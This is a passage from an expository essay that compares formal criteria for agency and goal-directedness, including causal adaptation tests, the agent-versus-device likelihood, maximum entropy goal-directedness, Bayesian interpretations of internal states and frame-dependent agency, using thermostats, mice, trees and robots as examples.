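Kosoy finds the same idea in the definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They score a policy π by

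Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so simple environments count for more.

For example, suppose a policy can press one of two levers ten times. In one environment, the left lever gives a reward of 0.1 per press and the right lever gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are reversed. A policy that always presses the left lever gets a total of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. A policy that starts on the left and switches if it gets no reward gets 1 and 0.9. If the two environments are equally complex, the policies' average rewards are 0.5 and 0.95. Someone who watched only the first environment could not tell the policies apart.

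Flint's definition puts AI in the same class as pandemics and global warming, and Kosoy uses learning to separate AI from them. The definition also covers vacuum decay, in which a particle accelerator tips a tiny region of space into a lower-energy state and the resulting bubble expands without limit. The bubble is very hard to stop, but it would not learn to get around an obstacle, and the precautions against it have little in common with those against AI.

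The criterion clearly excludes the bubble, but it is less clear whether it excludes pandemics. When bacteria are exposed to a new antibiotic, a few resistant ones may survive and multiply, so that the population thrives in the new environment. This is learning only if natural selection counts as learning. Ashby's homeostat, which changes its switch settings until its magnets settle, also copes with connections that were not specified in advance. A tree can grow in many soils and climates, but it learns little in any of them.

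Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't settle whether a system is an agent, because it measures degrees of intelligence without setting a threshold for agency. Even a policy that always presses the left lever scores above zero. The rewards also come from the environment, so the formula measures how well a policy would achieve goals set from outside, whether or not it has goals of its own.

### Choosing between uncertain outcomes

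Kosoy also mentions a smaller difference: Flint divides states into those inside the target set and those outside it, whereas a theory of agents usually gives each state a utility. Altair suggests that an agent might need utilities, while other optimizing systems need only an ordering, because an agent has to choose between uncertain outcomes.

Suppose five states, A to E, rank from worst to best, and an agent can either have C for certain or toss a coin that gives A or E. The ranking doesn't determine which option is better, because utilities with the same order can favor either one. If the utilities are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the coin toss is worth 5 on average and C is worth only 2. If they are 0, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the coin toss is still worth 5 on average, but C is worth 8.

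An agent could choose without utilities by always taking the option with the best worst case. It would take C here, and it would even prefer B for certain to a 99.9% chance of E and a 0.1% chance of A. This rule breaks one of the consistency conditions under which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that choices between gambles fit some utility function. Most people would still call someone who followed the rule an agent, though an extremely cautious one, so perhaps not every agent has utilities.

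*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) adopts a utility-based notion of agency and says that thermostats and cells are "agent-like" only in a broad and metaphorical sense. It contrasts this notion with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook classification, which begins with simple reflex agents that apply fixed rules to what they currently perceive. A thermostat would qualify as a simple reflex agent, so the disagreement about thermostats is partly about how broadly to define "agent".

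### Adapting to different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit meets this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does not meet it. Nothing could reduce the flow of water more, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

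The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability p and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

| Situation | p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Better choice |
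|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | left |
| Ice usually reverses the choice | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | left |
| Both changes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | right |

A real mouse could discover each change over repeated trials and adjust. A clockwork mouse that always went right would do equally well in the original situation, but it would also go right in the other three.

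The same method can distinguish an agent's goal from its means and side effects, which convergence alone cannot do. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adjust to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. If catching mice stopped leaving blood on the floor, a cat would hunt as before, which suggests that the blood was a side effect.

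Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, though real animals do not. Another is that the experimenter can make the necessary changes in a way the agent can detect.

A thermostat alone fails the test, because it would keep switching the heater on in cold weather even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters had always cooled rooms, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Likewise, they count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

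This reasoning makes it harder to say that evolution optimizes without an agent. A tree that bends towards light would keep bending towards it even if light became harmful, but over many generations natural selection would favour trees that bent away. The tree together with its evolution therefore adapts, at least roughly, to the effects of its behaviour, although natural selection has no foresight. Anyone who says that no agent is involved must either leave out the creation process or require more of an agent than adaptation.

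The result also depends on which variables the model includes. In one common form of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions guided by a "critic", which learns to predict rewards. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one. A human and a robot with the same utility are counted as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake to correct in later work.

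### Predicting a system from its goal

Dennett's intentional stance requires only that beliefs and desires predict a system's behaviour better than physics does in practice, not experiments on how the system would adapt. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three cases adapted from Dennett. Newton's laws directly predict the curved path of a falling stone, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not explain the curve. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". For the neural network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and useful, even when the network plays without searching ahead.

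Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a probability. If x is the sequence of inputs a system has received and y its outputs, then

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

M_d is the probability of the outputs if the system is a device, averaged over many possible rules for mapping inputs to outputs. M_g is the probability of the outputs if the system is an agent, averaged over many possible goals, assuming that an agent takes a best action for its goal with some unknown frequency and otherwise errs. The two hypotheses start out equally likely.

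The formula was tested on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it, while an agent headed for one of the balloons.

| Behaviour | More likely explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | device | over 10 million to 1 |
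| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach. The random walk shows a weakness of the method, since both hypotheses explain it badly and the formula doesn't include a third.

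Changing the hypotheses can also reverse the odds. In another test the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. The odds favour an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 if agents may change their goals, but they favour a device by about a trillion to 1 if each agent must keep a single goal.

Choosing the weights by the length of the shortest program doesn't remove this problem. Adding an interpreter of fixed length turns any program for an agent into a program for a device, so the device hypothesis is never much worse. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalizing computing time, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because their formula doesn't count the time agents spend planning. They suggest giving goals lower weights to compensate.

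Kenton and colleagues also object that if a system makes only one yes-or-no decision, a description of its goal is no shorter than a description of the decision. They add that the method is based only on what a system actually does, so it might wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They take a utility function and consider every level of success that a system could achieve by it. For each level they find the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. If q stands for any of these policies, the score of the system's actual policy π is

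MEG(π) = max_q E_π[Σ (log₂ q(action | situation) − log₂(1/n))],

where E_π is the average over π's behaviour, the sum runs over its decisions, and n is the number of actions available at each one. The score is the number of bits by which the best goal-based prediction beats random guessing. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give the same scores in a different unit.)

In their example, a mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards it scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because it is just as unlikely to do so by chance. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is zero when the system cannot affect the target.

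Even so, MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the target is a policy's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. They propose measuring goals over other variables, such as the state of the world. But a ball moving through syrup in a smooth bowl can still score as high as a perfect mouse. If we treat its direction, left or right, as a decision and its next position as the target, it scores 1 bit per step because it always moves towards the bottom. A thermostat that always switches its heater correctly gets the same score.

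Unlike the causal test, the score cannot distinguish means from ends. If a decision affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system must score at least as highly for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. In an experiment on a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell because more policies could reach the larger region. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the policy went to the nearest squares, as if its goal were to reach only those.

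The score also reflects only the situations a system encounters. Two nearly identical policies can score very differently if a different first move takes them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the result as evidence of goal-directedness, and a low score does not prove that a system has no goal.

### Interpreting states as beliefs

An observer can also look for beliefs in a system's internal states. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, begin with a "machine", which has a set of states and a rule that determines, perhaps with some randomness, how each input changes its state. An interpretation assigns a belief to every state, in the form of a probability distribution over something hidden, and adds a model of how the hidden thing produces inputs. It is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires.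 When the hidden thing never changes, and input s moves the machine from state y to state y′, this means

ψ(h | y′) = φ(s | h) ψ(h | y) / Σ φ(s | k) ψ(k | y),

where ψ(h | y) is the probability that state y assigns to hypothesis h, φ(s | h) is the probability of the input if h is true, and the sum runs over all hypotheses k.

One of their examples is a counter that stores only how many more heads than tails it has received. An observer can interpret it as working out whether a coin lands heads a quarter or three quarters of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of three quarters by three, and each tail divides them by three, so a count of 2 represents 90% confidence in three quarters. But the observer can instead suppose that the coin lands heads either a third or two thirds of the time. Each head then doubles the odds of two thirds, each tail halves them, and the same count represents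 80% confidence in two thirds. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing inside the counter makes one better than the other.

The beliefs need not be true, because the definition does not depend on the machine's surroundings. The counter would have the same interpretations if someone connected it to a door that strictly alternated between open and closed. Virgo and colleagues allow this deliberately, since a reasoner can be consistent but wrong.

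A consistent interpretation is easy to find for any deterministic machine, so requiring one doesn't exclude any of them. For example, suppose a ball's inputs are the pushes it receives, and a hypothetical second ball starts in the same state and receives the same pushes. The two balls' states always match, so the first ball's state can be read as a certain and correctly updated belief about the second ball. Some random machines, however, allow only trivial interpretations.

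Virgo and colleagues call a machine with a chosen interpretation a reasoner, but do not claim that this makes it an agent. They say it might deserve that word if one could also interpret it as acting deliberately on its beliefs and goals. Biehl and Virgo proposed a definition along these lines in 2022, according to MacDermott and colleagues. It treats a machine's states as beliefs about a decision problem whose true state is hidden.

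### Agency relative to a reference frame

The earlier criteria all depend on some choice by the observer, whether of variables, prior weights or interpretation. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. Each condition, they argue, requires a prior commitment:

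- **Boundary:** a person feeling their way with a stick can count as one system with the stick or as a separate one.
- **Source of action:** whether a causal model contains an agent depends on its variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
- **Goal:** a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal of outputting 20 degrees, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. One needs a principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to say which goals are meaningful.
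- **Adaptation:** a fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule counts.

A reference frame specifies a choice on each of the four points. Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has or lacks agency only relative to such a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave an exact definition of frames and a proof to later work. *Agency in Physics* (2020) takes a similar view. When physicists say that an agent compresses a gas, the agent may be a person pushing a piston or wind driving air down a mountain. Calling either one an agent means leaving its physical causes out of the account.

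*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with agency possible only in the highest.

A property can depend on a reference frame and still be a fact about the system, as a car's velocity does, so the objection is premature. Once the frame is fixed, the answer is no longer a matter of opinion. However, physicists have exact rules for converting velocities between frames, and they know which quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency yet, and they haven't shown that all frames are equally good. If a person counted as an agent in nearly every useful frame, and a rock in almost none, the difference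 between them would be quite robust even though each verdict required a frame. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose between frames, and mention predictive power as one possible principle.

### Four examples compared

In the table below, the thermostat only switches a heater on and off. The robot tries to get a ball to the bottom of a valley and learns from experience how its movements affect the ball. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the criterion rather than given or reported by its authors.

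| Criterion for an agent | Ball in a valley | Thermostat | Tree | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint's innermost class | no* | unclear* | no | yes |
| Optimization plus learning | no* | no* | slightly* | yes* |
| Utilities for uncertain outcomes | no* | no* | unclear* | yes, if it weighs risks* |
| Adapts if its actions have different effects | no* | no, but yes with its designers | no, but yes with natural selection* | yes* |
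| Intentional stance | no* | borderline | borderline* | yes* |
| Agent or device | device* | about even | depends on the prior weights* | agent* |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | up to the maximum* | up to the maximum* | above zero* | up to the maximum* |
| Consistent interpretation as a reasoner | possible* | possible* | possible, if deterministic* | possible* |
| Four conditions relative to a frame | depends on the frame | depends on the frame | depends on the frame | depends on the frame |

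The maximum-entropy score and the interpretation test do not distinguish the ball from the robot unless the observer first restricts what counts as a decision or a belief. The causal test does, but it requires someone to change how the world works and wait for the system to detect the change.

The verdicts on the robot also depend on its ability to learn. Suppose a factory robot carries out the same movements from a fixed program that its engineers never update. It may be just as easy to predict from its goal, so the intentional stance still suits it. But if someone swapped the wires to its motors, it would drive the ball uphill indefinitely, and by the causal test only the robot together with its engineers would be an agent.
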